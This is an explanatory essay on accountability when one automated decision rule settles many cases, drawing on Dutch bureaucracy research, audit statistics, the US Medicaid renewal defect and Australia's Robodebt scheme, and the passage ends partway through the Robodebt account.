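# Accountability When One Automated Decision Rule Is Applied to Many Cases

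## How can applying one rule to many cases separate people from outcomes?

Tax offices, benefit agencies, banks and employers make a very large number of decisions about people, and software now settles many of the routine cases without a clerk opening the file. Typically the organisation applies one automated rule to everyone within its scope. A mistake in the rule can affect thousands of people at once, and afterwards it is often hard to find anyone who decided that a particular person should lose a benefit or pay a fine. Researchers in public administration, philosophy, law and computer science study this problem. Much of their work predates the current generation of artificial intelligence, because the problem first appeared in bureaucracies that used ordinary computers.

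Suppose an agency has 100,000 benefit claims to settle. It can hire 1,000 caseworkers to settle 100 claims each, or it can write one procedure and have a computer apply it to every claim. Suppose also that the agency wrongly refuses 5,000 people either way. With caseworkers, each of those people can in principle find the official who read their file and refused the claim, but no official chose the total, which is the sum of about five wrong refusals per caseworker. With the single procedure, no official read the files or refused anyone in particular, but all 5,000 refusals result from what a few people designed and approved, perhaps years earlier. Whether someone answers for all 5,000 refusals then depends on how the agency organises itself.

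### Accountability, blame and liability

A *decision rule* is the fixed procedure that turns the data on a case into an outcome. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe three ways an organisation can create one. Programmers can translate a written policy into code. They can train a model to imitate judgements that people used to make informally, as with software that grades essays. Or they can search past data for patterns that predict something of interest, such as whether a borrower will repay, and use the prediction to decide the case. *Replication* means applying the same decision rule to many cases without a fresh human judgement in each. A clerk who follows a rule book exactly is also replicating a rule, though more slowly and with more mistakes than a computer.

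People use the word *accountability* for almost anything they like about an institution. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), likened the concept to a dustbin of good intentions and proposed a narrower one, which much later work has borrowed. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. Consequences range from fines and dismissal to bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, have no power to punish, but a parliament can act on what they find. By this test, an agency that only publishes its source code is not yet accountable, because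 it has not explained itself to anyone in particular and nobody has the standing to reject the explanation.

Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves praise or blame for what happened, and philosophers disagree about how it bears on accountability. Lechterman (2021) explains in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that one prominent view is that nobody can be accountable for a harm without also being responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, takes the opposite view that a person can owe an account of what a subordinate, a pet or a machine did. Legal liability concerns who must pay compensation or bear a legal penalty. Writers often conflate it with responsibility, a habit that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* criticises for narrowing the discussion to who pays.

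In the agency with the single procedure, blame, explanation and compensation can easily occur separately. A careless programmer may deserve blame without any forum asking for an explanation. A minister who did not know about the programmer's error may have to explain it to parliament and resign over it. The agency may pay compensation under a settlement in which nobody explains anything.

An *accountability gap* exists when harm has occurred but no forum can make any person or body explain it and face proportionate consequences. Lechterman traces such gaps to the failure of one of two conditions. The parties must broadly agree on who owes an account to whom, for what, and by which standard, and whoever owes the account must be able to give it. Disagreement on these terms is common even without computers. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which answers closely to the governments that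 authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, a software vendor can answer to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the rule on people, but not to those people.

### From caseworkers to system designers

The standard account of how officials stopped handling individual cases is Bovens and Zouridis's (2002) *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, which followed two large Dutch agencies over several decades, one paying student grants and the other collecting traffic fines. It starts from Michael Lipsky's idea of the street-level bureaucrat, an official who deals with citizens directly and has real discretion in applying the rules to them.

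Student grants once fitted that description well. Officials judged whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, and set the amount. They knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to see how they were doing. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and gave girls less than boys because girls could sew their own clothes. Sometimes the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education.

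By the mid-1960s the department had begun to mechanise. Each step it automated forced it to standardise the step before, because the computer could only print decisions from a fixed set, and that set required a fixed list of facts. By the early 1980s the officer could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposals, and in practice pressed a button to accept them. Under a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer produced the decision. A person assessed the application only if the student objected. About ten years later, applicants increasingly entered their own data, and the typing jobs began to disappear as well.

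Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case, and a judge could make the final decision. After 1990, a camera recorded the number plate and computers at a central collection agency generated the fine, which was a fixed amount based on how far the driver had exceeded the limit. Under the old system, a driver who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing might have persuaded the prosecutor to lower the fine, but the new law did not allow this. In the early years, the agency did not even print its telephone number on the penalty notice.

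Bovens and Zouridis named the successive stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. Their comparison, somewhat shortened, runs:

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Core staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion in applying the law | Ample | Little | None |

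They confined the claim to "decision-making factories" that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Later research complicates the claim. In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report studies in which inspectors kept some freedom by behaving strategically, and in which staff discretion persisted out of sight. Officials who enter the data can also still slant it. But the broad shift seems clear in routine tax and benefits cases, and it separates people from outcomes in four ways.

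### The decision moves from the case to the design

Caseworkers in a street-level office interpret vague statutory terms one file at a time, while designers in a system-level office settle what the terms mean once, before claimants apply. The designers choose definitions, decide what counts as an exception and determine which databases to connect. Bovens and Zouridis therefore regard system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts as the successors of the street-level bureaucrats, with the same power to make policy while appearing only to carry it out. In one of their examples, the designers of a student finance system built a particular reading of the rules on students' travel expenses into the algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected that reading. A single caseworker who made the same mistake would have misjudged only the files he or she handled.

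The people who make such choices may not think of them as decisions about anybody. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* draws on the legal scholar Danielle Citron's point that programmers who receive an imprecise policy will fill the gaps with their own judgement, and so take over authority that belongs to others. When a model finds its own patterns in data, perhaps nobody even wrote down the criterion that led to a given applicant's rejection. People chose the data, the outcome to predict and the error rate they would accept.

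A superior's signature on each decision, or an appeal to a court, catches an official who misjudges a case, but these older controls operate after the rule has been designed. Bovens and Zouridis argue that designers are in effect drafting rules, which makes their power a question of political control more than of the legality of one decision. In the agency from the opening comparison, a refused claimant's file would contain the data and the result, but probably nothing about the meeting three years earlier at which someone defined "household income".

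### Authorship splits among many people

The rule was probably shaped in more than one meeting. Policy staff write the requirements, lawyers interpret the statute, programmers write the code, other agencies supply the data, and a vendor may own the software. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 of "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who did what. Bovens adds that the people involved also change over time. Committee members inherit practices they did not start and leave before their own ideas take effect, so an organisation's conduct often comes from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

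Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing in 1996, as the first of four barriers to accountability, and returned to it with Cooper, Moss and Laufer in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). The original analysis found many hands at several levels. No one person in a software company makes every development decision, and separate teams build separate modules and borrow others. Finished systems also depend on other systems, and the fault may lie in the hardware. Machine learning adds more contributors. One group frames the problem and picks the data, another selects and trains the model, and a third monitors it in use. Any of them may be working from a general-purpose model that another company trained. A bias in the data can grow during later choices between models, so the fault lies partly in the data and partly in those choices. The 2022 paper nevertheless describes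 tracing such harms as an "addressable technical challenge". That seems right, because the contributors, though numerous, are finite and most of them leave traces.

Data sharing extends the chain beyond any one organisation. Zouridis and colleagues traced a Dutch taxpayer's income through it. The employer's payroll software calculates the wage tax. The figures then pass through the Employee Insurance Agency to the tax authority, whose computers produce the annual assessment. The assessment also fixes the citizen's official income, which goes into a national database used by agencies that run means-tested schemes. A payroll mistake could therefore lead to a refused allowance at an office that has had no dealings with the employer. In this system, and in the one for child benefit, the researchers found the content of the decision rules "virtually untraceable". Even IT experts could not separate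 the rules from the surrounding process, because the software was old and years of additions had obscured them.

Deployers also separate the people who choose a system from those who must work with it. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, note that staff who use algorithmic advice usually keep final responsibility for the decision, although few had any say in adopting the system and some only partly understand it. They describe a "responsibility vacuum", which they distinguish from the problem of many hands, where a group is responsible but nobody can work out each member's share. Albiston, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop*, summarise a November 2024 meeting of 78 researchers, officials and industry staff. They report that organisations still need to clarify who is responsible for what, and that many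 failures to comply with the law arise because developers do not know their obligations or are confused about them.

Bovens describes four ways a forum can hold someone to account when many people contributed to an outcome. It can treat the organisation as a single actor and sue it, which avoids the search for individuals. It can make the minister or director answer for everyone, as is usual in politics. It can pick any member to answer for the whole, which Bovens finds hard to reconcile with modern ideas of guilt except in small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, as a medical tribunal judges a doctor. Bovens thinks this last approach is the most morally adequate. A long chain of designers and suppliers obstructs it most, because someone has to reconstruct each contribution.

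### Volume outruns human attention

Suppose the agency with the single procedure had officials check every result. At ten minutes a file, 100,000 files would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. The thousand caseworkers could finish in under three days, but the agency bought the computer to replace them. It therefore checks only some of the files, and it matters which ones it chooses.

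Zouridis and colleagues report that computers settle some 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns that people in the Netherlands file each year, which leaves about 1.1 million for officials. For child benefit, which has just under 2 million claimants, the figure was 77 per cent in 2014. Software selects the cases that officials review. It sets aside tax returns that match its fraud-risk rules and, at the child benefit agency, cases with a foreign element for which the database lacks information. Officials therefore review the cases where the designers expected trouble. If the designers misunderstood what an ordinary case looks like, the software treats the resulting errors as ordinary cases, and an official sees one only when the person affected objects.

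Few speeding drivers objected to their fines. Bovens and Zouridis found that few cases ever reached the prosecutor, where a person first looked at them. A low number of objections may mean either that the fines were correct or, equally, that people pay small fines to be rid of them. The agency cannot tell which from the number alone.

### Those who see cases do not see the total

In a system-level office, a few staff still deal with citizens, either at the help desk or by handling complaints and objections. The cases they see come from people persistent enough to complain, so they cannot tell whether five similar complaints in a week reflect a problem affecting five people or five thousand. Managers, who monitor output, and data analysts, who look for patterns across the whole population, have a better view of the numbers. The designers, as Zouridis and colleagues put it, "never see an individual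 case".

Neither group is well placed to notice the *aggregate error*, the total of wrong outcomes across all cases, including how they fall on different people. A management report on volumes and processing times does not show it, because a wrong refusal takes as long to process as a right one. The Dutch student grants agency, for example, reorganised again about ten years after the 1986 reform, partly because its own management had concluded that the agency had lost sight of the student and become absorbed in processing forms. By then there were many complaints.

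Each of the thousand caseworkers saw a hundred whole cases. None saw the total, but each could notice when a rule was producing absurd results and bend it, or at least complain to a superior. When a single procedure replaces the caseworkers, this scattered knowledge is lost, and nothing automatically takes its place.

### Bugs, scapegoats and accountability sinks

These separations also give people excuses, which are largely the subject of Nissenbaum's other three barriers. One of these barriers is the "bug". If everyone accepts that software always contains errors, people can dismiss an error as bad luck and nobody's fault. Statistical models give this excuse a better basis than it used to have. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* gives the hypothetical example of a skin-cancer detector that should be right 94 per cent of the time. As long as it meets that figure, its developers can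 describe every wrong diagnosis as expected, even though there would be 6,000 of them among 100,000 patients. But someone decided that 94 per cent was good enough for this use, and a forum can ask that person why.

Another barrier is the use of the computer as a scapegoat. When people can blame a machine, they tend to stop looking for the humans behind it. Nissenbaum responds that blaming a computer is like blaming the bullet in a shooting, which played a part in the harm but intended nothing. The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. The software industry uses licence terms to keep the rights in a product while disclaiming liability for the damage it does. A deployer that buys a rule on such terms may find, when things go wrong, that the vendor owes it very little, and the vendor will owe the public less.

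In *The Unaccountability Machine*, the economist Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for a system that hands decisions over to a complex rule book or set of standard procedures, so that nobody can identify the source of a mistake. The term covers airlines that bump passengers off flights as well as algorithms. Davies also proposes what he calls a fundamental law, which Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes from the book: people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This explains why arguing with a help desk is so fruitless, since the employee who answers cannot change the outcome and the caller doesn't get to speak to the people who can change the rule. But it is surely too strong to say that nobody can identify the source of a mistake in any such system, because the court that examined the students' travel expenses found the faulty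 reading of the law without difficulty.

### Why one rule might be easier to answer for

There is a good case for the opposite view. The caseworkers in the old student grants office were identifiable, but this probably did little for the girl who could sew. Her official relied on a private prejudice that a colleague might not have shared. Zouridis and colleagues write that the Netherlands had no independent judge for administrative affairs before the end of the 1980s, few audits and hardly any external accountability of officials. Friedrich Hayek, the economist and critic of the welfare state, feared this kind of apparatus of petty officials with discretionary power. Bovens and Zouridis accept that the system-level bureaucracy deserves applause from Hayek's point of view, and Max Weber's, because it removes the official's personal bias from the decision. They also cite research by Groothuis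 and Svensson in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems supported them fully. Most of the remaining errors occurred where support was partial and civil servants relied on the system too much, so a partly automated office may be worse than one that is fully automated or not automated at all.

In the agency with 100,000 claims, an investigator trying to explain 5,000 wrong refusals by caseworkers would need the reasons of up to 1,000 people. Most of them will not remember the file, and some will make their reasons sound better than they were. Each caseworker's five mistakes in a hundred files will look like ordinary error, even if all the mistakes concern the same kind of claimant. With a single rule, the investigator has one text to examine, and can run it again on the old data, changing one fact at a time to see what alters the result. If the rule is wrong,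 the agency can correct it once, whereas retraining a thousand people takes months and works imperfectly. The investigator can also look for the person who authorised the rule, because, as Zouridis and colleagues observe, software engineers are influential but still need a decision by a minister or senior manager before a new application goes live. The problem of many hands also existed in committees and paper files long before software.

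In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan agree that automation makes decisions more consistent, because the same rule applies in the same way every time. But they object to comparing a machine with one person's unaided judgement. Hiring, credit and admissions already run on formal procedures with reasons, records and a right to challenge, which organisations adopted because individuals are inscrutable and biased. An automated rule has to match that standard, rather than merely be more consistent than an inconsistent official. The objection is fair for a well-run office, but weaker for the grants department that docked money for sewing.

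The argument for the single rule seems sound as a claim about what is possible. Whether a particular agency benefits depends on several conditions, and the Dutch cases show how easily they fail. Someone has to be able to extract the rule and read it in the form in which it ran. At the tax and child benefit agencies, not even the experts could do that. The rule also needs a *rule owner*, a named person with the authority to approve, change and stop it and a duty to answer for its results. A signature alone is a poor substitute. At the fines agency, a small group of developers, housed apart from the main organisation, proposed small improvements for management to accept. A manager can sign dozens of such changes without ever having approved their combined effect.

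The rule's owner must also know the total. If an agency never samples its routine cases for mistakes, the owner has nothing to explain and can honestly plead ignorance. Accountability also requires a forum that understands enough to question the owner closely. Bovens and Zouridis worried in 2002 that representative bodies had little expertise in information technology, and the 2020 follow-up study, citing a Dutch parliamentary enquiry, still described political control of IT specialists as quite limited. When the data come from elsewhere, as in both systems in that study, the owner also needs some control over the suppliers.

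Being able to correct a rule once is less useful than it appears if the correction applies only to future decisions. The Dutch systems had trouble giving decisions retroactive effect, which is one of the law's ordinary ways of repairing a mistake. When an agency withdrew a decision that had been recorded as a two-digit code, staff could not delete the code. They could only attach a note that it was wrong, while other agencies went on using the data.

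## How do errors from one shared rule differ from many separate errors?

If each of the agency's 100,000 claims has a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly refused, the expected number of errors is 5,000 whether caseworkers or a single procedure decides them. The example assumed exactly 5,000 errors in both cases, but the actual number can differ much more from 5,000 when one rule decides every claim. The errors also affect different people, and auditors need different methods to find them.

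### How far the total can stray

Let N be the number of cases, p the chance that any one of them goes wrong, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) the correlation between the errors in any two cases. The variance of the total, a measure of its spread, is then

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The first part, Np(1 − p), is the variance when the errors are independent. The bracket accounts for the effect of pairs. Each case forms a pair with N − 1 others, and if errors tend to occur together, every pair increases the variance. Menssen and Rathjens (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Overdispersed Binomial Endpoints*, use the same formula in toxicology, where the number of rats with tumours varies more from study to study than chance alone would explain.

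With ρ = 0, the variance of the agency's total number of errors is 4,750 and the standard deviation, its square root, is about 69. The total will almost always lie between 4,800 and 5,200. With ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 2,180, and a total of 3,000 or 7,000 would not be unusual. A correlation of 0.01 is too small to see by comparing two files, but it has a large effect on the total because 100,000 cases make almost five billion pairs.

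Here the correlation ρ describes the agency's uncertainty before anyone knows whether the rule is sound, so it applies even though a fixed rule gives the same answer every time. The true error rate might be 3 per cent or 8 per cent. Learning that the rule got one claim wrong makes it slightly more likely that the rule is bad, and therefore that it got the next claim wrong too. *A new regression model for overdispersed binomial data* describes how yes-or-no outcomes generally become dependent when the probability they share is itself random. On this reading, ρ = 0.01 means the agency expects an error rate of 5 per cent, give or take about 2.2 percentage points.

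Testing reduces this doubt. In the usual version of the model, ρ = 0.01 corresponds roughly to what an agency would know after checking 100 cases. If it checks another 1,000 and again finds about 5 per cent wrong, ρ falls to about 0.0009, and the standard deviation for the next 100,000 claims falls to about 660. The expected number of errors is still 5,000, but the agency can now predict the actual number much more accurately.

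One caseworker's errors are not fully independent either, because each caseworker has habits. Suppose the errors within one caseworker's 100 files have the same correlation of 0.01, but different caseworkers err independently. The standard deviation rises only from 69 to 97, since a bad caseworker can get at most 100 files wrong. A misleading training manual would correlate errors across all 1,000 caseworkers and make them behave more like a single rule.

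A wide spread is not bad in itself, because the rule may turn out much better than expected. It becomes a problem when harm grows faster than the number of errors. For example, an appeals office staffed for 5,000 objections may cope with 5,100 but be overwhelmed by 9,000.

### Noise and systematic error

*Noise* is variation in the answers given to similar cases, perhaps because different officials decided them. A *systematic error* is a wrong answer that the same facts produce every time. Following Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, *When is automated decision making legitimate?* makes a related distinction between decisions that are arbitrary because they are inconsistent and decisions that are arbitrary because they have no good basis. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers is consistent but has no good basis for the choice, so automating the method would not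 improve the team.

Suppose the agency's claims come up for renewal every year and nobody's circumstances change. If the caseworkers' errors are purely random, they will wrongly refuse about 250 of the 100,000 people two years running, and only 12 or 13 people three years running. A fixed rule will wrongly refuse the same 5,000 people every year because their cases share features the rule mishandles, and any other organisation that uses the rule will refuse them too.

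This happened on a large scale in Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. States run it under federal rules and normally check once a year whether each member still qualifies. They must first try to renew people from data they already hold, and may send a form only if that fails. CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), a letter from the responsible federal agency to the states, explains that some state systems checked the household instead of each person in it. When the data could not settle a parent's eligibility, these systems sent the household a form and, if nobody returned it, cancelled the children's cover as well.

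Children were affected most because their income limits are higher. The median state limit for children was 255 per cent of the federal poverty level, compared with 133 per cent or less for most adults in most states. If a family's income fell between the two limits, the state would often already have enough information to renew a child's coverage.

GAO's *Medicaid Eligibility* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that 29 states had broken the rule. About 420,000 eligible people temporarily lost coverage in 28 of those states, and the other state corrected the problem before anyone lost coverage. An early official count, in CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023), was 30 states and nearly 500,000 people.

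An official who opened one of these files would probably have seen only a parent who had ignored a letter, and many correct cancellations look the same. The error becomes obvious only when someone compares the child's income limit with the household's income, and its scale becomes clear only when someone does this across the whole state. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, seems to have had this sort of problem in mind when he warned in *Information Law and Automated Governance* (2023) that some bad outcomes of automation may be harder to spot than individual mistakes, and more systemic.

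### What an audit of 60 files can find

If an auditor draws n files at random and the error rate is p, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 60 files and an error rate of 5 per cent, that chance is about 95 per cent. If the auditor is looking for a particular fault that affects 0.5 per cent of cases, or 500 people in the agency's 100,000, the chance of finding it with 60 files falls to about 26 per cent. The auditor would have to read about 600 files to raise it to 95 per cent again.

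Real audits often use small samples. HUD (2011), the US housing department, gives its auditors a sample size of 48 when they can tolerate exceptions in 5 per cent of files, expect none and want 90 per cent confidence. That is reasonable for its purpose, but a sample of 48 would catch the 0.5 per cent fault only about one time in five. Finding no errors in a sample also doesn't show that there are none in the remaining files. In an accountants' table in McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, 300 files with no errors still leave an upper limit of 1.0 per cent on the error rate, and 500 leave 0.6 per cent. For the agency, those limits would be 1,000 and 600 people.

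All of this assumes that auditors recognise an error when they see one. An auditor who checked a cancelled Medicaid file against the state's own procedure, rather than federal law, would have found no error.

Auditors can improve their chances by *stratified sampling*, which means dividing the cases into groups and drawing some from each. Suppose all 500 errors fall on one uncommon type of family, which makes up 1,000 of the claimants, and the rule gets half of them wrong. A random sample of 60 will contain no such family more than half the time. If the auditor instead forms twelve groups, one of which is this family type, and draws five files from each, the chance of catching the fault is about 97 per cent for the same amount of reading. (To estimate the overall error rate from such a sample, the auditor has to weight each group by its true size.)

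It is hard to choose the groups before knowing what is wrong. USDS, the federal technology unit that first identified the Medicaid defect across several states, has published guidance, *Individual/household determinations*, listing signs that can help. For instance, a flag on one person may block the whole household from automatic renewal, or the system may apply the adult income limit to children. Either sign would lead an auditor to sample households whose members differ in age or kind of eligibility.

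Waiting for complaints is a poor way to find errors in a shared rule, especially if the errors favour the people they affect, who then have little reason to object. For example, GAO reports that a system defect in California kept about 175,000 people on Medicaid who should have left it.

### Testing on constructed cases

An auditor can also invent a claimant, work out the correct answer from the law and check whether the rule gives the same answer. The worked examples that CMS attached to its letter would make good tests. In one, Maria lives with her four-year-old child John in a state that covers adults up to 133 per cent of the poverty level and children up to 210 per cent. Their household income is 200 per cent of that level. The state should renew John's cover and send Maria a form, and John should stay covered even if she never returns it.

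A system that checks households would fail this test the first time anyone ran it, however many families resembled Maria and John. In a variation that tests how the system handles new information, Maria returns the form, and it shows an income of 230 per cent. John is now over the Medicaid limit but under the 250 per cent limit for CHIP, a related programme for children, so the state should move him to CHIP.

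Such tests depend on the tester reading the law correctly. Illinois officials told GAO that the state had not understood the federal guidance to require checking each individual, so its systems checked households. A tester who shared that understanding would have written down the wrong expected answer for John and recorded a pass. It therefore helps if someone outside the agency supplies the expected answers.

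### One rule, one repair

The same test is much less informative when people decide. If the agency gives Maria and John's file to one caseworker, it learns only what that caseworker decided that day. A fixed rule will give the same answer tomorrow, so the agency can keep its tests and rerun them all whenever it changes the software.

Finding a single error is also more useful when one rule decides every case. If the rule mishandled John, it mishandled everyone with the same relevant facts, and a database query may be able to list them. A caseworker's error is a reason to check that caseworker's other files, but it is little evidence about the other 999 caseworkers.

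USDS describes how a state could catch the errors from a known fault before anyone loses cover. The state copies its system and a month's real data into a separate test environment, runs the renewals there and uses a query to find the people the system wrongly cuts off. It then renews those people in the live system before the real run. Because the state checks everyone for that fault, it doesn't need to sample.

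Once CMS knew about the household error, it could order the same remedy everywhere. States had to pause the affected cancellations, restore cover back to the date of termination and correct their systems. States that could not quickly tell which members of a household had wrongly lost cover had to reinstate all of them. CMS officials said that all of the roughly 420,000 people had their cover back by January 2024. States probably could not have found and reversed 420,000 unrelated misjudgements in that time.

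Correcting the rule itself took longer. New York had wrongly dropped around 70,000 people in three months, about 41,000 of them children. PBS's *Medicaid coverage restored to about a half million people* reported that state workers would review households by hand until contractors could deliver a permanent fix early the following year. In April 2024, some states were still doing these checks manually. CMS officials warned GAO that changes to these systems can have unintended consequences for members. A faulty correction to a shared rule, like a good one, reaches everyone at once. Backdated insurance can pay old bills, but it doesn't undo the delay for people who put off treatment while uninsured.

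### Detecting discrimination

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known argument that a rule can be easier to investigate than a person. Suppose a firm rejects a woman for a sales job and she sues. If a manager made the decision, the court has to work out the manager's reasons. The manager may lie about them, or may not know them, because people often misunderstand why they chose as they did.

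If a trained model made the decision, the firm had to specify what the model should predict, which facts about applicants it could use and which past workers it should learn from. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that discrimination enters through these human choices, or through the way the firm carries out the training. They distinguish the *trainer*, the procedure that learns from past data, from the *screener*, the resulting rule for scoring applicants. Besides changing one fact about an applicant at a time, an investigator can run the screener on whole groups and compare their acceptance rates. The investigator can also train a new screener from the same materials. If it predicts much better than the firm's version, the firm either trained its screener badly or interfered with the training. Finally, the investigator can feed the trainer artificial data in which black applicants perform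 better than white ones. If the resulting screener still strongly favours white applicants, something in the training procedure is probably wrong.

Experiments can also test human decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues cite one by Bertrand and Mullainathan, in which résumés with typically African-American names drew far fewer calls from employers than similar résumés with common white names. But such a study shows a pattern across many employers and does little to explain why a particular manager rejected a particular applicant. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical method that requires no experiment. It looks for "unjustified" differences between similarly qualified people and works for both human and algorithmic decisions. A rule has the particular advantage that an investigator can test it on the individual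 plaintiff's case as often as necessary.

Running the screener will not reveal everything. A model that never receives an applicant's race can still use a correlated fact, such as neighbourhood, so changing a single entry may show nothing. If the firm trained the model to predict managers' ratings and the managers were biased, the model can predict those ratings accurately and still be unfair. The firm also never observes how rejected applicants would have performed, so wrongful rejections are harder to count than wrongful Medicaid cancellations, where the law determines the correct answer.

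The argument therefore depends on access. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, an investigator has to run an algorithm to know what it will do, so reading the code is not enough. The investigator needs the outcome the firm chose, the inputs it considered, the training data and procedure, and a working copy of the screener. Companies that handle huge streams of data, as in web search or online advertising, may not currently keep all of these. Public agencies often buy their systems from vendors who want the details kept secret to protect their intellectual property. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require storage and access, and they warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

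## Who answered for Australia's Robodebt scheme?

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated calculation to accuse several hundred thousand current and former welfare recipients of owing it money. The programme was officially called the Online Compliance Intervention but was publicly known as Robodebt. The calculation was simple enough to do on paper, and it was unlawful. There is unusually extensive evidence about who wrote, approved and defended it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023, and an anti-corruption body, a disciplinary inquiry and two class actions have examined many of the same events.

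### How averaging created false debts

Australian law sets each fortnight's income support according to what the recipient earned in that fortnight, but the tax office supplied earnings for the whole year. *Income averaging* means dividing the annual figure by 26 and treating the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and draws benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her earnings over the whole year assigns A$1,000 to each fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 (an illustrative rate), she appears to have been overpaid by A$450 each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, the system calculates a debt of A$5,850 even though she owes nothing.

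The method can also err in the recipient's favour. Someone who draws benefits all year and earns A$200 every second fortnight should lose A$650 at the same rate. Averaging gives that person A$100 in every fortnight, so the benefit doesn't fall. Averaging gives the correct result only for people with steady earnings. It systematically gets the wrong result for people who move in and out of work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. The departments had reason to know this. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, notes that data they already held contradicted the assumption of stable incomes.

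Welfare agencies had used averaging before Robodebt. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, they had matched their records against other agencies' data for more than 30 years and sometimes averaged the result. But experienced officers first asked employers and recipients for details, and averaged only when they could find nothing better. Robodebt started with the average. The system asked recipients to disprove the difference between the average and the income they had reported, and if they didn't, the department demanded the money. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so many people needed payslips that were several years old. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, point out that without payslips a debt was effectively impossible to contest.

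The Royal Commission found that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in the online phase. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Commission regarded the removal of the human element as a key factor in the harm. An officer who opened the woman's file and rang her former employer would have learned within minutes that she had stopped working in December.

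### The size of the scheme

In October 2014, analysts at the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits and recovered overpayments, counted 866,857 mismatches from three tax years that nobody had followed up. The department had enough staff to review about 30,000 a year by the traditional method, so clearing the backlog would have taken almost 29 years. The department planned to clear it in three years, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Early estimates put the savings at A$1 billion or more.

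The legal magazine LSJ reported that in the weeks before Christmas 2016, the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the aim was to make as many interventions in a week as the department had usually made in a year.

Newspapers and welfare groups were attacking the scheme by then, but about four-fifths of its reviews were still to come. The Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission lists 220,439 reviews before 2017, 681,292 in a second version of the programme from early 2017, and 247,459 in a third from October 2018. According to Carney, the scheme raised 794,000 false or legally unfounded debts against 526,000 people.

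### What each department knew before Cabinet approved the scheme

The idea began early in 2014 in the compliance branch of Human Services. A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for the policy and the legislation. In June, Jason Ryman, a director in the branch, wrote in a minute that legislation was "not a barrier" to averaging and that only departmental policy limited it to a last resort. His manager, Scott Britton, approved the minute. A departmental lawyer worried about the accuracy of the debts and suggested that letters refer to a "possible debt" without naming an amount. Ryman told colleagues that this "would appear to defeat the purpose".

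Officials from the two departments discussed the idea in October. Two people from Social Services who attended later testified to the National Anti-Corruption Commission that they had found the idea laughable, or so bad that it made them want to swear. They did not tell Human Services, where staff took the discussions as encouragement. Mark Withnell, Britton's superior, was more worried about losing the project. When Britton emailed Social Services the analysis of the backlog, Withnell complained that "now we have given away control of it!" and Britton withdrew the email.

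Social Services identified the legal defect within a week. Mark Jones, an assistant director, asked for internal advice on 31 October, and on 7 November David Mason, a policy official, replied that the law required fortnightly assessment and that averaging did not comply with it. He could not see how anyone would defend such debts in a tribunal or court, particularly when Human Services had the power to ask employers for the real figures. Murray Kimber, a branch manager, then told colleagues, including Serena Wilson, that they would rule out the idea and inform Human Services once the lawyers had confirmed the advice. The lawyers did so on 18 December in one cautious sentence, saying that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework", but nobody passed this on before the Christmas break.

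Human Services drafted a budget proposal. Staff tested averaging on cases from 2010–11 and found a debt in 94 per cent of them, but that proves little because these people's records already showed a mismatch. A second document recorded that averaging made debts 13.06 per cent larger, which should have led someone to ask which of the two amounts was correct. On the checklist attached to the draft, officials ticked "yes" to having assessed the legal risk and "no" to needing legislation. The commission found no evidence that any of the department's lawyers was involved in either answer.

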